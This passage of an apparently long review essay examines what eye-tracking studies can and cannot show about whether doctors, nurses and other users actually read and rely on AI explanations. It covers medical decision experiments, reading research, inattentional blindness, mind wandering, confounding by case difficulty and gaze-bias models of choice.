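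It seems, then, that doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice without studying the reasons for it or rechecking the patient. That isn't surprising, because they had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, and the researchers had deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so doctors didn't need an explanation to reject them. The explanations also gave them little reason to look again, because each patient came with the same four explanations whether the doses were safe or unsafe. Doctors might well read the reasons behind a borderline recommendation, especially if bad advice came with visibly bad reasons.

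The gaze data may also describe junior doctors better than senior ones. Senior doctors made up 55% of all participants but only 32% of those with usable gaze data. Festor and colleagues see no evidence that this biased the results. But junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so the two groups may have looked at the screen differently.

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether gaze was linked to decisions. For each drug, and separately for safe and unsafe doses, they compared the number of fixations with the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI system's recommendation. They found no strong evidence of a link. The result was the same when they used the distance between the final dose and the recommended dose, which avoids the erratic values that the weight of advice can produce. But with so few doctors, they could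 have missed a weak link.

Doctors may look at an explanation for a long time without finding it useful. The doctors in this study rated the usefulness of the three past cases at 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet they looked at the past cases more, relative to their size, than at any other explanation. The past cases contained the most text, so the doctors may have spent that time trying to work out how the cases related to the current patient.

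### Explanations that always came second

The doctors in the sepsis experiment always saw explanations, so we can't learn from it whether explanations helped. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) compared diagnoses made with and without explanations. Each of 76 dermatologists judged 16 magnified pictures of skin, eight of melanomas and eight of harmless moles, with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen. At least two weeks later, they judged the same pictures in the same order, but this time the AI system also named the features that supported its diagnosis and outlined them on the picture.

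Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of melanomas and of moles that a doctor identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The 2.8-point difference is statistically significant, but on 16 pictures it amounts to less than half a picture per doctor. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 had the same score.

The fixed order could explain a gain of this size. Nobody saw the explanations first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of having done the task before. In the second round, the dermatologists already knew the software and had practised on the same 16 cases. Some may have been more careful, and some may have remembered a picture that had puzzled them. Chanda and colleagues accept that the first round may have influenced the second and that differences in diligence could have affected the scores. They cite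 studies in which doctors were poor at recognising medical scans they had seen before, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular pictures. But people can improve at a task without remembering each example.

The order could also have made the explanations look less helpful if people were bored by the second round. Neither effect can be estimated from the study. In an earlier experiment by the same group, explanations raised accuracy slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The researchers could have addressed the order problem by giving half the dermatologists the explanations first, as Rollwagen and colleagues did with their nurses.

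Most of the dermatologists worked at home in front of a webcam, and 25 came in and wore a dedicated eye tracker. The gaze results cover 753 of the 1,216 diagnoses in each round. Without explanations, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per case when they agreed with the AI system and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, they averaged 16.7 when they agreed and 22.7 when they disagreed.

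Chanda and colleagues interpret the extra fixations as a sign that disagreement takes more mental work, and suggest that explanations may have redirected this work towards the reasons given. Their data offer little support for the second idea, because disagreement went with 5.4 extra fixations when there were no explanations to read and 6.0 when there were. Nearly all of the increase with disagreement must therefore have another cause. The two or three additional fixations in the second round, whether people agreed or not, could well come from reading the explanations, but the article's counts don't separate looks at the explanation from looks at the mole. Even a perfect eye tracker would struggle to separate them, because the outlines lay on the mole itself. Feng and Boyd-Graber's highlighted words would cause the same problem.

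The dermatologists' overall agreement with the AI system also changed very little. Among the diagnoses with gaze data, they agreed with it in 644 cases without explanations and 658 with them. The researchers could compare each dermatologist's two diagnoses of the same picture to see how many changed in each direction, and check whether dermatologists who looked longest at an explanation were more likely to switch. The fixed order would still confound this comparison, and a picture that made a doctor switch might also take longer to study.

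Combining data from two kinds of tracker caused a further problem. In the round with explanations, both webcam users and those with the dedicated device made slightly more fixations on harder pictures, with a correlation of 0.13 in each group. When the groups were pooled, the correlation was 0.01. The webcams recorded fewer than half as many fixations per picture as the dedicated device, which presumably hid the pattern. Someone who saw only the pooled result might have concluded that explanations made hard pictures as easy to look at as simple ones.

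### Towards the evidence or away from it

An explanation might work by getting people to look at the case again instead of persuading them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tests an explanation designed to do this. Its 56 participants, from medical students to senior doctors, each looked at 24 chest X-rays and decided whether there was fluid around the lungs. The AI advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half the participants had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card naming the part of the X-ray to check and the signs to look for there. The card didn't repeat the diagnosis or show the AI system's confidence.

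When the advice was wrong, people with the button moved their gaze between the advice and the X-ray an average of 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer, 5.12 seconds compared with 4.26. The study's statistical model uses logarithms, so we have to convert its coefficients to get the relative increase. For the number of moves (plus one, to allow for zeros), the conversion gives

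$$e^{0.311} \approx 1.36 \quad \text{with wrong advice}, \qquad e^{0.311 - 0.155} \approx 1.17 \quad \text{with right advice}.$$

With the button, participants looked back and forth about 36% more when the advice was wrong and 17% more when it was right. They also spent about 24% more time looking at the X-ray when the advice was wrong and 13% more when it was right.

People with the button also took longer over each decision, but the X-ray's share of that time didn't change, so they seem to have spent longer on the whole case without favouring the image. The longer decisions don't account for all of the extra back-and-forth movement, because their gaze also moved slightly faster. When the advice was wrong, it moved back and forth 1.09 times a second, compared with 0.91 for people without the button.

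The card told people to inspect the X-ray, so the extra inspection suggests that some followed its instructions. But a button labelled "View evidence" might make people more careful even if they never press it. The researchers could have tested this with a placebo card that said only "Please check the image". They also marked out the card as an area of interest, but they used that data to describe how people interacted with it, not as a main outcome.

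The article says only that people "were assigned" to the two groups and doesn't explain how. The group with the button had 28 members, 15 of them medical students, while the other group had 11 medical students. In the skin-cancer study, less experienced dermatologists tended to make more fixations, with a correlation of −0.44 between experience and fixations in the round without explanations. If the same is true of chest X-rays, some of the extra looking may come from the additional students. The main models didn't adjust for level of training.

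The difficulty of the X-rays could explain why people looked more when the advice was wrong. Each X-ray always came with the same advice, and the six with wrong advice may have been harder to read. The researchers adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty, but they acknowledge that this can't fully solve the problem. Difficulty matters less for the comparison between people with and without the button, because both groups saw the same X-rays.

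People with the button rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice (about 95 of 168 decisions), and people without it rejected 51.2% (about 86 of 168). Chance could easily produce this gap, and the researchers don't claim an improvement. They also don't test whether people rejected wrong advice more often on the X-rays where their gaze moved back and forth most. They recorded both gaze and decisions, so they could have reported that link, though the link alone wouldn't show which caused the other.

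By contrast, nurses who assessed an AI system's changes to a shift plan seem to have moved their attention from the plan towards the suggestions when they saw explanations. Rollwagen and colleagues found that the average time spent looking at the suggestions rose from 28 to 42 seconds with explanations, while the average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds. Only the changes in each area's share of viewing time were statistically reliable. The nurses saw the versions with and without explanations in random order, so we can attribute these changes to the explanations more confidently than in the X-ray or skin-cancer studies.

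The content of the explanations may account for the contrast. The X-ray card named a place to check, while the nurses got a reason they could accept without checking anything. This would help designers if it held up, but the two studies also differ in task, screen and measure. We also can't say that the nurses were wrong to look less at the plan. Checking less saves time when the advice is good but is risky when it is bad, and the study recorded only whether nurses accepted a suggestion, not whether they should have.

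### Two findings that don't add up to a third

In these experiments, what the AI system displays can change where people look. Doctors looked more at the AI screen when it showed dangerous doses, and nurses looked less at the shift plan when the system gave reasons. Gaze is also sometimes related to decisions, but more looking can mean either agreement or doubt. People who looked longer at the suggested grid agreed with it slightly more, while dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI system.

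Together, the two findings don't show that explanations change decisions by changing where people look, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose dermatologists make 14 fixations on an easy picture and reject the AI system's diagnosis 5% of the time, and make 20 fixations on a hard picture and reject it 30% of the time. Adding an explanation raises the counts to 17 and 23 because everyone glances at it, but it changes nobody's mind, so the rejection rates stay at 5% and 30%. The explanation increases looking, and more looking goes with more rejection, so a researcher who multiplied the two relationships together would wrongly conclude that the explanation increased rejection.

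Of the six experiments, only the sepsis experiment reports separate fixation counts for explanations and also compares gaze with decisions. It found no clear link, but it was too small to rule one out. A test of use would also need to change the explanations and keep the advice the same, and the researchers did the opposite. The fact-checking experiment comes closest to such a test because its researchers varied a panel's content and kept its format constant, but the content they varied was the answer itself.

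| Study | What the researchers randomised | Where they counted looks | Link between gaze and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Huang | Accuracy of the AI system | Advice; there was no explanation | Weak: correlation of 0.19 with agreement |
| Sun and colleagues | No advice, correct advice or incorrect advice, in balanced order | Evidence, advice panel and rating panel | Software predicted accuracy from gaze, but the pattern changed with the advice |
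| Nagendran and colleagues, Festor and colleagues | Safe or unsafe doses, in partly random order; explanations stayed the same | Advice and explanations separately | No clear link with the influence of advice; small sample |
| Chanda and colleagues | Which set of pictures each dermatologist saw; explanations always came second | Pictures and explanations together | More fixations when dermatologists disagreed with the AI system, with or without explanations |
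| *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* | Order of the X-rays; the article doesn't say whether chance decided who had the button | Mainly advice and X-ray | Not tested |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | Order of the versions with and without explanations | Advice and explanation as one area; shift plan | Not tested; acceptance hardly changed |

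## Whether looking at an explanation means taking it in

People don't always take in what they look at, and they can take in some things without looking at them. Yet researchers who count looks at an explanation usually assume that people process whatever their eyes rest on. If a doctor looks at an AI system's reasons for two seconds, these researchers treat this as two seconds of thinking about the reasons. The assumption comes from research on reading, where it works fairly well.

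### The eye–mind assumption

In 1980, the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed a theory of reading that rests on two assumptions. The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it. The eye–mind assumption is that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the reader is processing it. If both are true, the time a reader spends looking at a word measures how much mental work the word takes. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes using records of eye fixations to build computer models of how people read.

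Later research supports a loose version of this idea. People look longer at long words, rare words and words they couldn't have predicted from the sentence. That would be hard to explain if the pace of eye movements didn't depend on what the reader was thinking.

The strict version fails because readers don't look at every word they take in. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, explain that readers often skip a word because it is short or predictable, or because they identified it while still looking at the word before. Their 56 Finnish participants, who read a novel, skipped words of fewer than five letters over 75% of the time. The Quizbowl players who may have stumbled over the "not" in the Copernicus snippet could have read that word without looking directly at it. Researchers can therefore rely more on counts of looks at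 whole sentences or panels than on counts of looks at single words.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

People often fail to notice an obvious object when their attention is on something else, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested this by asking 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for small white nodules that might be cancer. They had added a picture of a gorilla to a few of the images. Only four of the radiologists noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later paper on the same effect.

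Drew, Võ and Wolfe also recorded where the radiologists looked, and 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. If the four who noticed it also looked straight at it, then three-quarters of those who did so missed it. In *When Experts Go Blind* (Hughes, 2013), Drew said that "looking at something and seeing it are different".

Users know that an explanation is there and what it is for, so they should miss it less often than an unexpected gorilla, but they may still miss parts of it that they aren't looking for. A radiologist who checks a heatmap only to see whether it covers the tumour might not notice that it also covers a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, which would be a good reason to distrust the AI system. Radiologists can miss relevant things in scans this way too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the research, found five papers on radiology,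 and some of the unexpected objects in them were medically important, such as a large breast mass. Five papers aren't enough to say how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Missed tumours that radiologists had looked at

Radiologists also miss things they are searching for. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, then sorted the misses by how long the radiologist had looked at the nodule. Kundel and Nodine called a miss a search error if the radiologist never fixated within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. They called it a recognition error if the radiologist looked for less than 600 milliseconds, meaning that the radiologist hadn't picked the nodule out from the background. They called it a decision error if the radiologist looked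 for longer, meaning that the radiologist had seen something there and wrongly dismissed it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

So radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. These percentages leave out the nodules they found, so they don't mean that looking usually fails. Suppose radiologists find 70 of 100 nodules and miss the other 30 in these proportions. They will have looked at the 70 they found and 21 they missed, so they found 77% of the 91 nodules they looked at. If Kundel and Nodine's labels are right, more than half of those 21 misses were decision errors, in which the radiologist took in the nodule but misjudged it. The equivalent for an explanation would be reading the reasons and wrongly rejecting them.

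The labels may be wrong, however, because viewing time is only indirect evidence of what someone was thinking. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit can put errors in the wrong category. A single limit would work even worse for explanations, because 600 milliseconds is long enough to read a confidence score but far too short to read a paragraph. The distance limit of 2.8 degrees is also generous. It covers about 2.9 cm on a screen 60 cm away, so a radiologist inspecting a nearby rib could count as having looked at the nodule.

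Counting only long looks doesn't solve the problem. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, radiologists looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed. When they fixated a nodule but still missed it, they looked at it for an average of 3.10 seconds. A long look may be a sign of doubt or confusion, as it may have been for the intensive-care doctors who looked a lot at past cases they rated nearly useless.

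The mix of errors also changes with the display. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* reports that decision errors are the most common kind in chest X-rays, but one study of lung CT scans found relatively few. When radiologists watched a simulated flight through the colon, they looked at nearly everything, so they made almost no search errors, and most of their misses were recognition errors. A researcher who knows how often people look at something and still miss it on one display therefore can't assume the same rate on another.

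### Eyes that keep moving while the mind wanders

People sometimes reach the bottom of a page and realise that they remember none of it. Mézière and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's minds wander 20–40% of the time they are reading. In one experiment, four people read the whole of *Sense and Sensibility* in front of an eye tracker. Every few minutes, they were prompted to say whether their minds had been wandering, and on average they said yes to about 9% of the prompts. While their minds wandered, their eyes kept moving through the text, but their fixations were longer and depended less on how long or rare the words were.

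To find out whether gaze reliably differs when people's minds wander, Mézière and colleagues combined results from 16 datasets, including that one. For most measures, they expressed the difference as

$$d = \frac{\text{average when attentive} - \text{average when wandering}}{\text{standard deviation when attentive}},$$

so a d of 1 means that the two averages differ by as much as attentive reading typically varies. For the total time that people spent looking at each word, d was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.24. For the time on a word before the eyes first left it, d was 0.02. These are the measures closest to the dwell times in studies of explanations, and they hardly differed between attentive readers and people who were thinking about something else.

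Two other measures did differ. People skipped more words when their minds wandered (d of −0.24) and made fewer fixations on each word (0.90), although the second result comes from only four datasets, whose results varied a lot. Software that combines many measures detects mind wandering better than any single measure, and Mézière and colleagues cite accuracies of 59% to 74%. Such software could help estimate how often a group's attention drifts, but it would often be wrong about an individual.

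Researchers disagree about some of the signs of mind wandering. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a review of how to detect a viewer's mental state, links mind wandering to more frequent blinks, both when people read and when they look at pictures. Mézière and colleagues, however, found almost no average difference in blinking across seven reading datasets.

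A more promising sign is whether a person's gaze responds to the words. When the Finnish readers' minds wandered, the length and rarity of a word had less effect on whether they skipped it. They were also less likely to go back to a long word that they had skipped. But this test needs hundreds of words, and an explanation may have thirty. People's minds probably also wander less during a two-sentence explanation than during a novel, at least until they have seen fifty similar explanations.

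### What people take in without looking

People see fine detail only in the middle of their view, in an area about two degrees across, or 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. They can't read ordinary text more than a word or two ahead without moving their eyes, but they can notice colour, movement and large shapes much further out. They can also attend to one place while looking at another, which psychologists call covert attention. A driver does this when looking at the car ahead while keeping track of a cyclist to one side.

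*Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports an experiment on what radiologists can get from a brief view of a chest X-ray. Some of the X-rays had a nodule on one side. The radiologists' task was to detect something else, and the X-ray was irrelevant to it, but the nodule still shifted their attention to its side. It did not shift the attention of people without medical training. When asked to look for the nodules in these brief displays, radiologists were right 64% of the time. This suggests that trained people can respond to a detail before they have had time to inspect it. It doesn't show that people can read an explanation without looking at it, because the radiologists were looking at the screen throughout.

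This problem affects coloured highlights much more than paragraphs of evidence. A Quizbowl player who is reading the third line of a question can notice that a lot of the first line has turned yellow, conclude that the computer has found good matches, and buzz. The eye tracker would record no look at the highlighted words after they changed colour. The player would have buzzed at the same moment if the researchers had highlighted different words of the same total length, so the player used the amount of highlighting but not the choice of words. With two colours, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people could also get a rough idea of how much counted for and against the AI system's answer.

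People get much less from an evidence passage at the edge of their view. They might notice that it is long, or pick up a name next to the word they are looking at, but they couldn't follow its argument.

### Predicting comprehension from gaze

If looking at a text meant understanding it, software should be able to predict from people's eye movements whether they understood what they read. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, using recordings of 360 adults reading newspaper articles. After each paragraph, which averaged 109 words, the reader answered a multiple-choice question on a new screen and couldn't go back to the text. Half the readers saw the question before they read the paragraph. The software had to predict whether each answer was right.

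Shubi and colleagues scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the percentage of right answers that the software identified and the percentage of wrong answers that it identified. Guessing scores 50%, and models that used only gaze scored between 51% and 53%. The best model that used both gaze and text scored 59.2% for people who hadn't seen the question in advance and 58.0% for those who had.

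Shubi and colleagues also trained a model on the text alone, and it did almost as well, scoring 58.7% and 57.1%. It could learn which questions were hard, partly from how other people had answered them. Adding gaze raised the scores by 0.5 and 0.9 points, and neither improvement was statistically significant. Gaze did help significantly in some narrower tests. For instance, when the task was to predict which of the four answers a person would choose, adding gaze raised the score from 28.2% to 30.5% for people who knew the question in advance, where guessing would give 25%.

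Newer models haven't done much better. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared test for comparing methods on the same data. *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a small model that combines fixations with word length and rarity. The measure was the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.50. The model reached 0.554 for readers it hadn't seen before and 0.529 for new texts. *LEXIC* reports that the best published range on the benchmark is 0.56 to 0.63, for models that also use a language model to process the text.

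These results slightly understate what eye tracking can show about the use of explanations. Nearly everyone in Shubi and colleagues' recordings was reading properly, and 81.2% of the answers were right when people hadn't seen the question in advance. More than half of the wrong answers came from readers who had found the relevant information but misunderstood it. It should be easier for software to distinguish people who read an explanation from people who skipped it, and skipping is common in practice. But the recordings came from an excellent laboratory tracker, and a study with webcams would have much poorer data.

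Gaze seems to be a better guide to how people read than to whether they understood a particular point. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports relatively high accuracy in distinguishing ordinary reading from a search for specific information. Similar software might detect whether a user read the AI system's reasons through or only scanned them for the answer.

Gaze can also be more closely related to comprehension when researchers compare people's total scores. In *Visual guidance patterns and comprehension mechanisms in children's nonlinear picture book reading*, age and reading ability accounted for 32.1% of the variation in 64 children's comprehension scores. Adding four measures of gaze raised this to 58.4%. Four useless measures would have added about 4 percentage points by chance in a group of that size, so most of the increase is probably real. But the researchers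 fitted the model to these same children's total scores, and didn't test whether it could predict a new child's answer to a particular question. The best of the four measures was how often children moved their gaze between different regions of the page. Children may do this because they understand the story, so it needn't be a cause of their comprehension.

### What a look is worth for each kind of explanation

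How much a researcher can conclude from whether someone looked at an explanation depends on how detailed it is and whether it covers something people would look at anyway.

| Explanation | If the person looked | If the person didn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence passage or written reasons | They could have read it; fixations along most of the lines make this likely, but don't show that they understood it | They almost certainly didn't take in what it said |
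| Highlighted words within a question or review | They may have been reading the text as usual | They may still have noticed how much was highlighted and in what colours |
| Heatmap or outline on an image | They may have been inspecting the image itself | They may still have noticed roughly where the coloured area was, but not the fine detail in it |
| Confidence score or other short label | A glance was long enough to read it | They probably didn't read it if it was far from where they were looking; if it was close, they may have |

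In every row, people who didn't look at the explanation may still have been more careful or more trusting just because they knew it was there.

### Asking people what they took in

Researchers can find out more by asking questions about the explanation after the decision. Some people will guess the answer or know it already, so the researchers should put the same question to a comparable group that never saw the explanation. If a share p of the first group and a share g of the second group answer correctly, the share who took in the fact is roughly

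$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}.$$

With 58% right in the first group and 30% in the second, k is 0.28 / 0.70, or 40%. This assumes that people who saw the explanation but didn't take in the fact do as well as those who never saw it. People who took in the fact and then forgot it are also counted as not having taken it in, so the question should come soon after the decision.

People who expect such questions may read more carefully, and Shubi and colleagues warn that this could have affected their own recordings. Readers who saw the question in advance answered 86.9% of questions correctly, compared with 81.2% for the others, so people do change how they read to suit a question. A surprise question avoids this but works only once per person, so it can give a fair estimate for a group but can't show which explanations one person took in over a whole session.

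Another option is to plant something odd in the text and see who notices. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave doctors four written radiology reports to interpret, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*. Spillner and colleagues similarly hid an instruction in an AI system's explanation. Someone who reports the oddity has read that sentence. But anyone who notices it may start to distrust the other explanations, so the oddity should come in the last case.

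Thinking aloud gives a fuller record, because people may mention a detail they could only have got from the explanation. But talking can make people work harder or differently, and it can also change the gaze data. People tend to keep looking at whatever they are describing, which lengthens their dwell times, so researchers shouldn't compare those times with times from people who worked in silence. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people decide in silence, then playing back the gaze recording and asking what they were thinking at each point. However, people who see that they looked at the explanation may invent a reason for it.

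Interrupting people to ask whether they were paying attention, as in the research on mind wandering, relies less on memory. It still depends on honest answers, and people may concentrate harder after the first interruption because they expect another.

Recall questions and gaze records work best together. A person who can repeat a detail from the explanation must have taken it in, but may have read it only after choosing an answer. The gaze record can show whether they looked at it before or after the choice.

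## Whether attention shapes the decision or follows from it

Even if an eye tracker recorded exactly how much of an explanation each person took in, and those who took in more decided differently, there could be three reasons for the difference. Reading the explanation may have changed their minds. They may already have been leaning towards a decision and looked at the explanation because of that, for instance to check an answer they had just chosen. Or something else, such as a difficult case, may have affected both where they looked and what they decided.

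### A benefit that looks like a cost

Difficulty can make a helpful explanation look harmful. Suppose half the cases in a study are easy and half are hard. Without looking at the explanation, people get 80% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones right, and looking adds 10 points to both. But people mostly look when they are stuck, so they look in 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. With 100 cases of each kind, the results are:

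| | Looked at the explanation | Didn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 64 of 80 right (80%) |
| Hard cases | 40 of 80 right (50%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) |
| All cases | 58 of 100 right (58%) | 72 of 100 right (72%) |

Looking is worth 10 points in the easy cases and 10 points in the hard ones, yet across all the cases it seems to cost 14. This happens because most of the cases in which people looked were hard. If people hadn't looked in those 100 cases, they would have got 16 easy ones and 32 hard ones right, which is 48%. So the gap has two parts:

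$$58 - 72 = (58 - 48) + (48 - 72) = 10 - 24$$

Looking adds 10 points, and the harder mix of cases takes away 24. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

In a randomised trial of the same explanation, if it only helps people who look at it, people without it would get 60% right and people with it would get 65% right (130 of 200). Showing the explanation would therefore raise accuracy by 5 points. A researcher who used an eye tracker in this trial and compared answers given with and without looking at the explanation might wrongly conclude that it does harm.

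### Comparing people on the same case

Comparing looking with not looking separately for easy and hard cases gives the correct 10-point gain, but only if the researcher knows which cases are hard. Suppose the difficulty rating is wrong for one case in five. For cases rated easy, people would get 70% right when they looked and 78% when they didn't. For cases rated hard, the figures would be 52% and 60%. Looking would still seem to lower accuracy by about 8 points in each group. The chest X-ray study with the "View evidence" button adjusted for a rough rating of this kind.

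Researchers can do without a rating if they compare different people on exactly the same case, but a case isn't equally hard for everyone. A Quizbowl player who knows Thoreau's essay can ignore the passage and answer correctly, while a player who has never heard of it may read the passage and still answer wrong. The same reversal as in the table can therefore appear within a single question, with players who know the essay in place of the easy cases and players who don't in place of the hard ones.

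Comparing the decisions each person made with and without looking at the explanation controls for lasting differences in skill and diligence between people, but it brings back the differences between cases. A statistical model with a separate baseline for every person and every case can handle both, as long as people saw many cases. It can't account for a particular case being hard for a particular person, such as the one poll-tax question that a strong player happens not to know.

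Researchers can reduce this last problem by asking for a first answer, and how confident the person is in it, before showing the explanation. The explanation can't affect either of these, so they are safe to hold constant, unlike the buzzing point. But people can also start to doubt later. A confident doctor might notice that the AI system's dose is far from her own, which might lead her both to read the reasons and to reject the dose. Among doctors who started out equally confident about the same patient, those who looked at the reasons would then reject the dose more often, even if the reasons influenced nobody.

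Cao and Huang took one of these precautions in their experiment with coloured cubes. People spent 17% of their viewing time on the AI system's grid when working out the view from below, and 13% when working out the easier view from above. They also got fewer squares right from below (87%, compared with 97%). Cao and Huang therefore calculated the correlation between looking and agreement separately for each view. This prevents the difference between the views from distorting the result, but some puzzles from below were probably harder than others, and some people were probably better at them.

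### Longer looks as agreement and as doubt

Cao and Huang expected people to look longer at the AI system's suggestion when they relied on it more. They based this partly on the gaze bias effect, the tendency to look longer at the option one ends up choosing. If a preference makes people look longer, looking is a result of the decision rather than its cause. After finding that looking and agreement did go together, Cao and Huang proposed a loop in which looking at the suggestion makes people like it more, and liking it makes them look at it more, until they agree with it. Their experiment didn't test either direction of influence because it didn't control how long people looked.

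Most of the participants who mentioned the AI system said they simply finished the puzzle and then compared answers. The timing of their looks fits this. On the easier puzzles, they spent 9% of their viewing time on the grid in the first half of the period after it appeared, and about 17% in the second half. If people had already decided on an answer by then, these later looks could confirm it or lead to a correction, but they couldn't have produced it.

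In the sepsis experiment, extra looks seemed to signal scrutiny instead, because the doctors looked more at the dangerous doses and refused most of them. Each interpretation may be right for its own task. But software that treated long looks as reliance would have rated these doctors as relying most on the doses they were about to refuse.

### Faces that people look at longer

The idea that looking and liking feed each other comes from *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (Shimojo, Simion and colleagues, 2003). Participants saw pairs of faces and chose the more attractive one. At first they looked at both faces equally, but their gaze gradually shifted towards the one they would choose. Shimojo and colleagues call this pattern the gaze cascade. When the faces were about equally attractive, the share of gaze on the chosen face reached 83% just before the decision, according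 to Caltech, where Shimojo worked. When one face was much more attractive, the share rose above 70%.

The cascade alone doesn't show that looking changes preferences, because people might make up their minds and then look at their choice while they press the button. Shimojo and colleagues argue against this because the shift was weaker when people had to choose the rounder face. However, *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults* cites later studies that found similar patterns when people weren't judging what they preferred. It also describes a rival explanation, selective encoding, in which people look longer at the features that matter for the decision.

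*Eye Movements in Risky Choice* points out that researchers have to control eye movements to find out whether looking affects choice. Shimojo and colleagues did this in a further experiment by showing the faces one at a time on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300, so that people had to move their eyes back and forth. After two rounds, people had no real preference for the face they had seen longer, but after twelve they chose it about 59% of the time.

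When the faces alternated in the centre of the screen, so that people didn't have to move their eyes, the extra viewing time made no difference. Shimojo and colleagues conclude that changing a preference takes an active shift of gaze, not just exposure. The groups had only 10 to 15 people each, so the 59% is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008), in *Biasing simple choices by manipulating relative visual attention*, controlled how long people looked at each of two items, such as foods. People were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an appealing item when they had looked at it for longer, but 7% less likely to choose an unappealing one. Extra looking therefore seems to give more weight to what people already think of an item, rather than simply making them choose it.

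### A model in which evidence builds up faster for what people look at

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published a model in 2010 that accounts for both results. It treats a choice between two options as a running balance of evidence, x, which starts at zero. The person chooses the left option if x rises to an upper limit and the right option if it falls to a lower one. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, write the change from one moment to the next as

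$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\,(A_{\text{left}} - \theta A_{\text{right}}) + W$$

while the person looks left, and

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\,(\theta A_{\text{left}} - A_{\text{right}}) + W$$

while the person looks right. The two A's are the values of the options, d sets how fast evidence builds up, and W is random noise. The number θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the option that the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, it makes no difference where the person looks.

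If θ is 0.5 and both options are worth 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 while the person looks left, so the balance moves towards the left option. While the person looks right, the bracket equals −0.25, and the balance moves just as fast towards the right option. If both options are unpleasant and worth −0.5, a look to the left gives −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which moves the balance away from the left option. Armel and colleagues found this pattern.

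Where a person looks matters much less when one option is clearly better. With values of 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right, looking left gives 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in favour of the left, and looking right still gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in favour of the left. Evidence for the better option builds up wherever the person looks, but more slowly when they look at the worse one. Falandays and colleagues therefore expect gaze to have a meaningful influence only when people value the two options about equally.

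The model has fitted people's choices closely, and *Modelling moral choice as a diffusion process dependent on visual fixations* (Pärnamets, Balkenius and Richardson, 2014) extended it to moral questions that people answered at their own pace. But a good fit to data like these can't show whether looking shapes the decision or follows from it. The model assumes that looking speeds up the accumulation of evidence, and a model in which people look at whatever they are about to choose could produce many of the same patterns.

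### Interrupting people while they look

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried to influence moral choices by controlling when people had to answer. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". Software secretly picked one at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the software removed the answers and prompted the participant to choose. The 20 participants chose the target 58.2% of the time. In a repeat, 21 people who could also answer before the prompt chose the target in 55.4% of the trials in which they waited for it.

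Pärnamets and colleagues conclude that gaze influences moral decisions as well as reflecting them. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it randomised when the software interrupted people, not where they looked. People's eyes may just show which answer they currently favour, and the software may have interrupted them when they favoured the target. If the effect is real, it is still good evidence that the timing of a question can change the answer.

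Newell and Le Pelley challenged the effect itself in 2018. If participants hadn't looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the software asked them to choose anyway. Pärnamets and colleagues left these timed-out trials out of their main analysis, which can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose people have already made up their minds and the interruption changes no answers. In 50 of 100 trials, the target is the answer they prefer, so they look at it for long enough and choose it. In the other 50, the target is the answer they reject, and in 20 of these they barely glance at it, so time runs out. Dropping those 20 trials raises the share in which people appear to choose the target from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80).

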